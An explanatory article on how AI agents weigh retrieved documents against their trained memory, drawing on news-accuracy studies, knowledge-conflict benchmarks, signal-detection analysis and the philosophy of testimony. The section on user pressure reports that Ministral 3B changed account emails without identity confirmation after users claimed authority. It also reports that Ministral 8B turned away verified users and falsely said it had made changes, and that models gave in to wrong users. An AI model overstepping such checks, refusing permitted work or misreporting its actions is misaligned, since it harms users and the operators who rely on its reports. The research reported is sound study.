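# When an AI agent should trust retrieved sources over what it remembers

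## What an agent remembers, what it looks up, and how the two disagree

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run a search, open a file or call another program. To answer a factual question, it can draw on facts the model learned in training and documents it looks up while it works. The two usually agree. When they don't, the agent needs a policy for choosing between them, because either can be out of date, mistaken or deliberately corrupted.

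In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked how AI assistants handle news questions. One question was "Who is the Pope?" Francis had died on 21 April 2025 and Leo XIV had succeeded him on 8 May, but in the last days of May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope at least once. Gemini cited no page for the name. ChatGPT's sources included an irrelevant Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave the date of his death, but still called him the current pope.

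### Facts in the weights

A language model is a network of numerical weights, usually billions of them. During training, a program feeds the network text, has it predict each next word, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. Many pages written between 2013 and 2025 state in some form that Francis is pope. Training on each of them made the model slightly more likely to complete "the current pope is" with his name. Researchers call what a model can state from its weights alone "parametric knowledge", because the weights are the model's parameters. It is often called "memory" or "recall" for short.

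Training does not store where a fact came from. An encyclopedia entry, a forum joke and a forged press release all have the same kind of effect, slightly changing model weights that countless other texts also change. A model may add "according to Reuters" to an answer, but it learned to produce that phrase in training too.

Tracing an answer back to its origin is hard even for specialists. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes two families of methods. One identifies the training texts that most influenced an answer, and the other identifies the parts of the network that produced it. Augenstein's group compared the two and got different explanations for the same predictions. Further training on the supposedly most influential texts worked no better than training on an equal number picked at random. The methods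 also require a lot of computation and full access to the weights, which users of most commercial models do not have.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing about the world. The cutoff is blurry because developers collect the data before much has been written about the most recent events. A model whose data run to the summer of 2025 may well have seen some pages that name Leo XIV as pope, but far more that name Francis.

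### From query to answer

An agent can get around the cutoff by retrieving documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation, which has four steps. The agent writes a query, such as "current pope". A search system scores documents against the query and returns a ranked list. The agent, or the software around it, copies passages from the top-ranked documents into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. The model then writes its answer one word at a time, as it would without the passages.

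Most of the trouble starts at that last step. The retrieved passage and the model's training both affect the probability of each next word, and the finished sentence doesn't show which was responsible. Copilot's answer about Francis seems to combine the two, with the date of death taken from the page and "the current pope" from memory. This is an inference, because the journalists saw only the finished answers and citations, not what happened inside the assistant.

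### How each side goes wrong

Memory goes out of date, as it apparently did with Francis. The German international broadcaster DW found the same problem in its part of the study, where an assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. A model can also confabulate, inventing a name, date or quotation because the sentence calls for one. Asked about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity supplied a statement by a city council spokesperson that the BBC's evaluators could not find in the cited article or anywhere else. Finally, a model can accurately recall a false claim it learned from a text. This may be the most awkward of the three failures, because recall has worked as it should and the answer will look as solid as any other.

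Retrieval fails differently. The search may return the wrong passage, like the article about Yle. It may return an old page: Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" based on a BBC article from 2006. The page may be wrong, or it may never have been meant as fact, as when Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk from a satirical segment on Radio France. Someone may also have planted the text to mislead. Huo reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), however, that popular chatbots mostly debunked state-spread falsehoods when NPR and NewsGuard tested them.

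An agent can also find a good page and misreport it. Gemini cited a White House document for the claim that American tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items". The document described tariffs on Canada and Mexico as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

The EBU and BBC evaluators found a significant problem of some kind in 45 percent of 2,709 answers, and a significant accuracy problem in 20 percent. They tested the free versions available in mid-2025, which newer models have since replaced, so the percentages don't describe current models. But the same type of error persists. For a later benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and found that they still sometimes presented outdated information as current.

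### Three kinds of conflict

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sorted the possible disagreements into three kinds, and researchers still use their scheme.

In a context–memory conflict, something in the prompt contradicts what the model recalls, as when the model recalls Francis as pope but a page lists Leo XIV. If the contradicting text is a retrieved document, the conflict is more specifically called a memory–source conflict. Xu and colleagues trace these conflicts to two causes. Either the world has changed since training, in which case the page is normally right, or someone has put misinformation into the page, in which case it is wrong. The two causes call for opposite choices. Xu and colleagues judged the remedies available in 2024 ineffective because they did not distinguish between the causes, and considered a blanket preference for either side undesirable.

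In an inter-context conflict, one document contradicts another. A search for the current pope might return a profile from 2024 beside a news report from May 2025. Such conflicts are common on the open web. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google return conflicting evidence. Many agents also keep notes from earlier sessions. Products tend to call these notes "memory", but the agent loads them into the prompt like any other document, so a clash between them and another document is also an inter-context conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), a benchmark for clashes between such notes and an agent's stored procedures, classifies those clashes this way.

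The third kind, intra-memory conflict, occurs when a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question. Contradictory training texts are the main cause. Randomness in how the model picks words adds to the inconsistency, and later edits to the weights can too.

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created such conflicts deliberately. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave half of them a second biography that differed in one fact, such as the university attended. They then trained several small existing models further on the whole set, and trained comparison models on a version without the contradictions. GPT-2 XL, an old model, computes its answer in 48 successive layers. Both versions of it grew steadily more certain of an answer up to about layer 40. After that, the version trained on consistent data kept growing more certain,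 while the other became less certain as the rival fact gained probability. The other models behaved similarly. Both facts seem to be stored in the weights and to compete in the late layers. The researchers could change the outcome by intervening in those layers, though much less reliably for real facts than for invented ones.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for the same thing in ordinary training data. They collected 8,746 handovers of posts, including heads of state, chief executives and football-style head coaches, and asked four small open models about each one in two ways: "Who is the…?" and "As of [date], who was the…?" They excluded every handover for which a model could not produce the newer name at all. In 4 to 10 percent of the remainder, the model favoured the old holder when asked the plain question, although the dated question brought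 out the new one. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer name in 61 to 81 percent of these cases. So an agent that names Francis may also have the fact about Leo but favour the older one. A detector that Hossain and colleagues trained to spot such questions from the model's internal state did hardly better than chance.

Conflicts between memory and retrieved text arise less often in practice than the experiments might suggest. Most studies manufacture their contradictions, for instance by swapping one name for another in a passage. Augenstein compared such passages with ones from real searches on factual claims and found that the real ones rarely conflicted with memory.

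### Who is right: four cases

Suppose someone asks an agent at the end of May 2025 who the Pope is, and the agent's memory disagrees with the source it retrieves. There are four possibilities.

| Case | The model recalls | The retrieved page names |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | Leo XIV | Francis, in a profile from 2024 |
| Source right | Francis | Leo XIV, in a news report from that month |
| Both wrong | Francis | A cardinal whose election was a hoax |
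| Both right, on different readings | Leo XIV | Tawadros II, pope of the Coptic Orthodox Church |

When an agent remembers one name and a page gives another, it can't tell from the disagreement alone which is right. It needs further evidence, such as the page's date or some idea of its own training cutoff. An agent that always follows the page, or never does, will be right in some of these cases and wrong in others.

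If memory and the retrieved source are both wrong, no rule for choosing between them can help, and the agent has to find a third source or decline to give a definite answer. The two can also be wrong in the same way. A model that recalls Francis and retrieves the 2024 profile finds no conflict, so nothing prompts it to look again. Agreement should reassure the agent only to the extent that memory and the source could have gone wrong independently.

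When an agent's memory and a retrieved source disagree, both are right more often than you might expect, because people leave so much out of their questions. Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington's occupation, since one man of that name was the first American president and another was a jazz trombonist. They also mention the question of which COVID-19 vaccine "our government" authorised first, where the answer depends on the country. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave rules that hold in one of the United Kingdom's four nations as if they held in all of them.

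Two different answers can both be right for different times, just as they can for different places. The pope was Francis in March 2025 and Leo XIV in June. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) classes a conflict as temporal if every text was true at its own date, and as misinformation if some text was never true. The 2024 profile of Francis was true when written, but it gives the wrong answer to who is pope today. The paper also separates out answers that differ only in how specific they are, such as "in 2025" and "on 8 May 2025", which don't need resolving.

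### Reporting a document, or saying what is true

People also ask agents to summarise reports, translate letters and pull figures out of contracts. In these tasks, they want to know what is in the document. If an agent is given the 2024 profile and asked whom it names as pope, it should answer Francis. An agent that "corrects" this to Leo XIV has failed at the task, even though its information is more current.

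An answer is faithful if it reports the contents of the supplied document, even if the document is wrong, and correct if it is true. A single answer can be both when the page is accurate and up to date. With the old profile, the agent has to know which one the user wants, and a test of faithfulness will penalise the answer that a test of correctness rewards.

Models do not separate the two jobs cleanly. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflict fixed and varied the task. They first recorded what each model answered from memory, counting an answer only if it stayed the same across several rewordings of the question. Then they supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the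 pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, mixed what it remembered with what it read even when told to use only one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was absurd than if it agreed with memory. When told to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it was 89.2 percent accurate with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an absurd one, and 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction. Firmer instructions changed the scores but did not remove the pattern. Only copying a sentence straight from the passage was more or less unaffected. The memory task scored each model against its own earlier answer, whether or not that answer was true, so these figures show how well GPT-5.2 kept memory and passage separate, not how often it was factually correct.

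Sun and colleagues also had the models restate the passage before answering. This made them rely more on the passage, which helped when they were asked to report its contents but hurt when they had to answer from memory. A developer who tunes an agent to stick to its documents should expect the same trade-off. Sometimes the agent can avoid it by giving both answers and labelling them, as some researchers recommend. For example, it could answer that the profile names Francis, who has since died, and that the Pope is now Leo XIV.

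## Measuring how agents choose between memory and source

Researchers usually test how an agent handles a conflict between memory and source by asking it the same question twice. The first time, the agent gets no documents, so its answer shows what it remembers. The second time, the prompt includes a passage with a different answer, and the researchers record whether the agent keeps its first answer or switches to the passage's. Repeating this over several hundred questions gives the share of conflicts in which the agent follows the source.

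The share of passages an agent follows is hard to interpret without knowing whether the passages were true. Following 90 percent of them is a fault only if they are false. A fair test therefore needs both questions that the model answers correctly from memory, paired with false passages, and questions that it gets wrong, paired with true ones. Some tests use only false passages, so an agent that ignored everything it read would get full marks.

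### Early experiments

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used both kinds. They assembled 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, and the years, names and places in Wikipedia articles, each with a text containing the answer. Then they falsified the texts to different degrees. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with a similar real name, an invented one or a silly one. For example, Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

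GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, took the text's answer 90 percent of the time when the text was right and its memory was wrong, and 61 percent of the time when the text was wrong and its memory was right. The paper's best-known finding, that models override their correct knowledge over 60 percent of the time, is based on the 61 percent figure and a similar one for GPT-3.5. The other four models overrode correct knowledge in 31 to 53 percent of cases, with Anthropic's Claude Opus the lowest.

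The more extreme a false value was, the less likely models were to accept it. When asked for the maximum daily dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o recalled 20 mg, although the correct figure in the data was 30 mg. It switched to 45 mg when the text gave that figure, but stayed with 20 mg when the text gave 300 mg. Models also followed the text less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Each 10-point increase in the probability a model put on its answer lowered the share of texts it followed by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

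Wu and colleagues warn that false documents are much more common in their data than in real use, so these rates do not predict real-world performance. The prompt also instructed models to "use the following pieces of retrieved context to answer the question", so a model that repeated a false dose was following instructions. GPT-4 followed the text less often when prompted to use reasonable judgement.

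A year earlier, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had shown that whether a model accepts a false passage depends heavily on how the passage is written. Previous experiments mostly took a true passage and swapped one name for another. In one example, London replaces Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA, but the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. When Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer, most models adopted that answer. Given two such passages and none supporting its remembered answer, GPT-4 kept that answer in 9 percent of cases and ChatGPT in 4 percent.

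The results changed when the model also saw a passage supporting its memory. GPT-4 kept its own answer in 65 percent of cases when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and in 50 percent when one supported it and two contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it need not be a fault. If memory counts as evidence at all, it should break a tie between two equally good passages. The effect of passage order is harder to defend, because order had nothing to do with truth here. Llama 2 7B, a small open model, kept its own answer in 33 percent of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 83 percent when it came last.

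### Why the results differ so much

Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in the text they gave models and found that the models kept their own answers about 47 percent of the time. When Xie and colleagues used fluent false passages, models followed the text about 96 percent of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes this gap to the quality of the false text, and argues that many other apparent contradictions arise because researchers put models in different situations without noticing.

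To test the idea, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 short factual questions, each with a one-sentence document containing a false answer. In one condition, the document came before the question. In another, the model answered from memory before seeing the document. For 100 of the questions, a further condition included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table shows the percentage of false documents that each model followed.

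| Model | Document alone | After the model has answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 71 |

The same model can seem to trust documents too much or too little, depending on which column of results you read. Models were also less likely to abandon well-known facts, but for most models this was true only after they had already given an answer. When GPT-5.5 had already answered, it followed 95 percent of false documents about obscure subjects and 71 percent of those about famous ones. Telling it in a single message that it had previously given a certain answer had almost no effect. It had to have actually given the answer earlier in the conversation.

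Every document was false, so these figures measure how often models accept bad sources, not how often they accept good ones. The models were also often wrong without a document. GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent of the questions correctly from memory and DeepSeek V3 only 40 percent, so in many of the cases counted as "following", the model replaced one wrong answer with another.

Even within one column, the kind of document makes a difference. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5, when told to use its own knowledge, resisted false documents far better than GPT-5.2 had resisted plausible contradictions in a similar test by Sun and colleagues. Besides the difference in models, Sun and colleagues used real passages that support a defensible answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata used a bare sentence naming a random person.

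A developer who wants to predict an agent's behavior should therefore test it under its real working conditions. The middle column most closely matches an agent that drafts an answer before it searches, and the first column most closely matches one whose software pastes search results above the question.

### Memory, user and document together

In a conversation, the user may also make claims. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school arithmetic. They put each question in 13 ways: alone, with a right or wrong claim from either a user or a document, and with one claim from each, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. User and document claims had the same content, so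 any difference in the answers should come from which source the claim was attributed to.

They then estimated how much each source raised the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, a correct claim from a user multiplied the odds by about 8, a correct claim from a document by about 11, and knowing the answer unaided by 70. Across all the models, the document had a larger effect than the user in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set.

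Models seem to develop this preference late in training. After only their first round of training, Llama models favoured the user on average, while the finished versions favoured the document. The preference almost disappeared when Li and colleagues wrote claims to suit each question instead of inserting the answer into a stock template. The natural wording made the claims more persuasive overall and the source label less important.

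Most models were bad at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, and Li and colleagues call such models "impressionable". On average, the models accepted a correct claim 78 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the question set and the source, but kept a correct answer only 31 to 41 percent of the time when given an incorrect claim.

That judgment seems fair for the everyday questions but a little harsh for the arithmetic. Most models had to answer with a single letter and no working, and Llama 3 8B got only 32 percent of the sums right that way. It is reasonable for a model to accept help with a sum it can't do, and some of the right answers it gave up were probably lucky guesses. The arithmetic also tests calculation more than recall. Qwen3 8B scored 50 percent when it answered immediately and 95 percent when it could reason first.

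### Discrimination and readiness to concede

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can measure how well an agent tells right sources from wrong ones. It combines the hit rate H, the share of right sources whose answer the agent adopts, with the false-alarm rate F, the share of wrong sources whose answer it adopts. Neither rate is enough alone, because an agent that readily accepts sources will have a high H and a high F, and one that rarely accepts them will have a low H and a low F.

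The theory treats each decision as a threshold on a scale. In every conflict the agent has some degree of conviction that the source is right, and it concedes if that conviction passes the threshold. Conviction varies from case to case in a bell curve. If the agent has any judgement, the curve for right sources sits higher on the scale than the curve for wrong ones. Two numbers then describe the agent:

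d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance in standard deviations between the peaks of the two curves. An agent that concedes equally often to right and wrong sources has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is negative when the agent concedes easily and positive when the agent is reluctant to concede.

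Imaginary agent A accepts 90 percent of right sources and 80 percent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44 and a c of −1.06. Imaginary agent B accepts 60 percent of right sources and 10 percent of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 and a c of 0.51. A corrects more of its mistakes, but mainly because it accepts most sources, right or wrong. B is much better at telling right sources from wrong ones, but it is often too reluctant to accept the right ones.

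The rates in *ClashEval* give a d′ of about 1.0 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Claude Opus, and 0.7 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. GPT-4o and Claude Opus both accepted 90 percent of correct documents, so they would have scored the same on a test with only correct documents. All six models have a negative c, as expected with a prompt that told them to use the document.

The same calculation makes another result easier to interpret. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents on similar subjects to each prompt, both GPT-4o and Claude Opus accepted fewer false values. This was a real improvement for GPT-4o, whose d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.4. But Claude Opus also accepted fewer correct values, 78 percent instead of 90, and its d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.5.

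### Users who cite sources

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to seven models, including two from OpenAI's GPT-6 family. In its tests, users disputed a model's answer, sometimes by citing a source, but the model never saw a retrieved page and could not look one up.

The study began with 1,860 questions in law, health, business, computing, science and mathematics. Each model answered every question four times, and the study kept only the questions on which that model gave the same answer each time. This left up to 150 questions that the model got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A scripted user then pushed for a different answer, which was wrong in the first group and right in the second. The user disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand up to five times, or cited a textbook. Except when repeating the demand, the user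 became more forceful over three turns. A control user only asked the model to double-check. The runs without special instructions came to about 23,000 conversations.

The two GPT-6 models were best at telling right users from wrong ones, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. The Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to almost everyone, right or wrong, so its d′ and c mean little. Size did not explain the pattern, since the smallest Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, gave in to wrong users less often than Llama 3.3 70B.

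The next table shows what changed when the user cited a textbook instead of simply disagreeing. The first number in each pair is for plain disagreement and the second for a citation.

| Model | Accepts a right user (%) | Gives in to a wrong user (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 40 → 70 | 3 → 14 | 1.63 → 1.58 | 1.08 → 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 46 → 67 | 4 → 14 | 1.64 → 1.50 | 0.92 → 0.32 |
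| Ministral 3 14B | 83 → 86 | 53 → 78 | 0.89 → 0.32 | −0.51 → −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 84 → 91 | 56 → 81 | 0.85 → 0.44 | −0.56 → −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 90 → 86 | 74 → 74 | 0.62 → 0.43 | −0.95 → −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 → 93 | 55 → 97 | 0.68 → −0.45 | −0.47 → −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 → 98 | 99 → 96 | not meaningful | not meaningful |

A citation made five of the seven models more likely to concede, and it made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The user named a textbook and an edition but did not say what the book contained, so the citation gave the agent no argument to assess. The books cited for wrong answers did not exist, yet DeepSeek conceded to 97 percent of the users who cited them.

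Those invented books also make the result harder to interpret, because users who were right always cited real textbooks, such as *Gray's Anatomy for Students*. A model that recognised the real titles could have told the two groups apart without checking the answer itself. The experiment can't distinguish the ability to recognise titles from the ability to check answers.

Stronger wording made little difference to how often agents conceded. Only Ministral 14B conceded reliably more often to more forceful statements, and the GPT-6 models conceded less often. Agents that gave in usually did so at the first challenge. Basta and colleagues predicted that a careful agent would ignore mere insistence, based on the theory of epistemic vigilance, which explains how people avoid being misled by others. Most models did reasonably well on that narrow point.

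They also tried an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It told the agent to recheck its answer when a user insisted or claimed expertise, but to change it only for an argument or fact that held up. With this instruction, GPT-6 Luna gave in to 1 percent of users who claimed expertise and were wrong, down from 7 percent. But it also gave in to only 32 percent of those who were right, down from 61 percent. Its c rose from 0.60 to 1.40, while its d′ hardly changed. Ministral 3B gave in about as often as before.

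The instruction reliably improved discrimination only for Llama, and part of that gain is an artefact, because Llama had started so close to 100 percent both in conceding to wrong users and in accepting right ones that there was no discrimination to measure. Under claimed expertise, Llama's wrong concessions fell from 97 to 11 percent with the instruction, but its acceptance of right users also fell, from 99 to 38 percent. Reporting only the fall in wrong concessions would have greatly overstated the instruction's benefit.

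An instruction can sometimes make a model better at telling right claims from wrong ones, rather than just more or less willing to accept claims. When Li and colleagues told Qwen3 8B to rely only on its own knowledge, it kept its right answers against wrong claims 57 percent of the time, up from 45 percent, and accepted right claims about as often as before. This result comes from one small model answering multiple-choice questions.

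In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues tested whether user pressure could make models take a forbidden action, rather than just give up an answer. The models worked as customer-support agents who could change an account's email address only after the system had confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never made the change without that confirmation in 960 conversations each, however hard the user pushed. Ministral 3B made it without confirmation in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after the user had claimed some authority. Ministral 8B instead turned away half of the properly verified users and falsely told another 20 percent that it had changed the address.

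Unlike the question-answering agents, the support agents had a confirmation from the system that they could rely on. That may be why they held firm, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. For retrieved pages, the closest evidence is still *ClashEval* and the comparison by Li and colleagues, who found that a document usually carries more weight than a user. A GPT-6 model's d′ may not be 1.6 when it reads a web page.

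### How often is the source right?

Discrimination and bias describe the agent. How many conflicts it gets right also depends on how often the source is right in the conflicts it meets, which is the base rate. If exactly one side is right in every conflict and the source is right in a share p of them, the agent's accuracy is

pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

The first term is the share of cases where the source is right and the agent accepts it, and the second is the share where the source is wrong and the agent rejects it. For agent A with p at 50 percent, the sum is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 55 percent. The table also shows results for other base rates and for an agent that always follows the source.

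| Agent | Source right in 50% of conflicts | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (accepts 90% of right and 80% of wrong sources) | 55% | 69% | 83% |
| B (accepts 60% of right and 10% of wrong sources) | 75% | 69% | 63% |
| Always follows the source | 50% | 70% | 90% |

B does much better than A when sources are right half the time. They tie when sources are right 70 percent of the time, and A is well ahead at 90 percent. B would therefore score higher on a benchmark with equal numbers of true and false documents, but it would be the wrong choice for a company whose agent reads a well-kept internal database.

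When 90 percent of sources are right, an agent that always trusts them beats both of the others. B's judgement is still useful, though. If B kept its d′ of 1.53 but lowered its threshold until it accepted nearly 99 percent of right sources and 75 percent of wrong ones, it would score about 91 percent. That is only a small gain over blind trust because there are so few errors to catch.

The ranking of real models can reverse in the same way. For disputes in which the user cites a textbook, the rates measured by Basta and colleagues imply that GPT-6 Luna would settle 76 percent correctly and DeepSeek 48 percent if users were right half the time. If users were right 90 percent of the time, Luna would settle 69 percent correctly and DeepSeek 84 percent. These figures count every refusal to concede as a kept answer, which slightly overstates both models' scores, but the effect is far too small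 to explain the reversal.

An agent must be tested on the mix of true and false documents it will meet in use. Most experiments set this mix for the researcher's convenience, and the results don't carry over to a different one. A developer can estimate the real mix by sampling conflicts between memory and source from the agent's logs and having someone check which was right. Separate estimates for different kinds of question are useful because a news page that contradicts a model about this week's events is usually right, but the same may not hold for a forum post about drug doses.

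### Flaws in the tests

Even at the right base rate, a test can mislead if its conflicts are unrealistic. Random swaps produce some very odd claims, such as a document in Jeripity Venkata's data that names Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model that rejects this can spot an absurdity, but that tells us little about how it will treat a page that is wrong but plausible. Of the 60 documents that Llama 4 Maverick resisted in the simplest condition, a minority contained impossibilities of this sort.

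Fluent false passages written by a model avoid this problem, but they argue for one wrong answer from start to finish. Web pages that contain honest mistakes usually support the wrong answer less consistently. A test built from model-written passages therefore measures how agents handle deliberate deception more than how they handle ordinary error.

Many tests also make the agent choose between its own answer and the document's, so it gets no credit for reporting that they disagree. Sun and colleagues included a task with two conflicting passages where the right response was to give both answers. GPT-5.2 scored about 60 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 67 when it was absurd. An agent that reports disagreements could score badly on most other tests.

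Mistakes in the answer key can also distort the results. A worked example in *ClashEval* gives the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating as about 49 seconds, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour. A model that refused to accept this figure from a document would be marked wrong. Basta and colleagues found a related error in their own data. Their software had marked some correct answers as wrong because of a difference in formatting, so the "correcting" user was urging the agent to adopt the answer it had already given. They removed 1,078 conversations, about 5 percent of those in which the user was supposed to be right.

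Errors in the answer key distort the results more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the questions that a strong model is marked wrong on. GPT-6 Luna Pro consistently disagreed with the key on only 167 of the 1,777 questions that Basta and colleagues could compare. If 3 percent of all the keys were wrong and the model consistently gave the true answer to those questions, they would make up 53 of the 167, almost a third. The model should resist the user on all 53, but the test would count its resistance as a failure to accept correction. Without those questions, its acceptance rate under plain disagreement would be nearly 60 percent instead of the measured 40 percent. The 3 percent is only an assumption, but it shows how a small error rate in the key can make a good model's acceptance rate look much too low.

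Marking can also go wrong. Free-text answers take a long time to mark by hand, so researchers often have another model compare them with a reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the reference contradicts the grader's memory. The researchers replaced the reference answers to questions from four collections with false ones, then showed 13 grader models one candidate answer that matched the false reference and another that matched the original. The graders only had to check whether each candidate agreed with the reference.

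GPT-4o correctly graded 98.5 percent of answers to a set of science questions when given the original references, but only 49.8 percent when given randomly swapped ones. A grader that rejected every answer would score 50 percent, and the typical error was to reject an answer that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose false references that agreed with a grader's own mistaken beliefs, so the graders could grade against a false reference, but their own knowledge interfered when it conflicted with the reference.

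In a conflict test, an agent that repeats a false passage should match the false reference, but this kind of grader marks it as a mismatch, so the researcher undercounts how often agents repeat false passages. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, although the same request helped when the false reference was plausible.

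Sun and colleagues saw the problem in their own test. One question asked whether you can treat a toothache without a dentist, and the expected answer was yes. The passage given to the model recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The model repeated this advice, including the claim that home treatment works, but GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.90.

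Evidence from actual grading suggests that stronger models make better graders, although Sun and colleagues suspect the opposite because GPT-5.2 had more trouble than weaker models in separating its memory from a passage. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any comparison by Lee and colleagues. On the science questions, the version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost 14 points, while the ordinary version lost 49. Results graded by GPT-4o deserve the most suspicion. With a newer grader, it is still worth marking a sample by hand, including answers that are false but match the reference, because a grader is most likely to get those wrong.

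## Choosing a default: believe unless there is reason to doubt, or the reverse

Tests can measure how readily an agent accepts what it reads, but someone still has to decide how readily it should. The agent usually knows almost nothing about who wrote a page or why, so it has to rely on a default. It can believe a statement unless there is a reason to doubt it, or withhold belief until there is a reason to believe it.

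Philosophers have debated which default people should use since the eighteenth century. They call the subject testimony, which covers any spoken or written statement offered as information. Almost all of them accept that people learn from one another. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018), they mostly disagree about how and when this happens.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the dispute with an example in which two people tell you that your team won last night. One is a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, the other is a stranger, and you have no reason to doubt either. You are clearly justified in believing your friend, but it is much less clear whether you may believe the stranger. An agent searching the open web usually faces the second case, because most of the pages it finds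 come from strangers.

### Two conditions for belief

Reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a statement only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable and has no undefeated defeater. Those positive reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. A defeater is a reason to think that a statement is false or its source unreliable, and it is undefeated if nothing else the hearer knows cancels it. For example, hearing that your friend left a match at half-time is a defeater for her report of the match, but learning that she watched the rest on television cancels it.

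Reductionism gets its name from the claim that learning from testimony reduces to more familiar ways of learning. You hear a statement, remember how such statements have turned out before, and infer that this one is probably true. The view is usually traced to David Hume, who wrote in his 1748 essay on miracles that we trust reports because of "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". The essay is better known for a maxim about weighing a report against the improbability of the event.

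Anti-reductionists keep only the second condition, so a hearer may believe a speaker as long as there is no undefeated defeater. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that God had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe one another. In 1993, Tyler Burge defended a modern version called the Acceptance Principle. Graham (2016) explains in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* that, under this principle, a person is entitled to accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Burge's reason was that an intelligible statement is already a sign of a rational source.

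In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, Jonathan Adler compares the anti-reductionist rule to a computer that saves a file to the current drive unless the user chooses another. Under this rule, the hearer doesn't have to search for reasons to believe what they are told or for reasons to doubt it.

### Can anyone check enough to earn trust?

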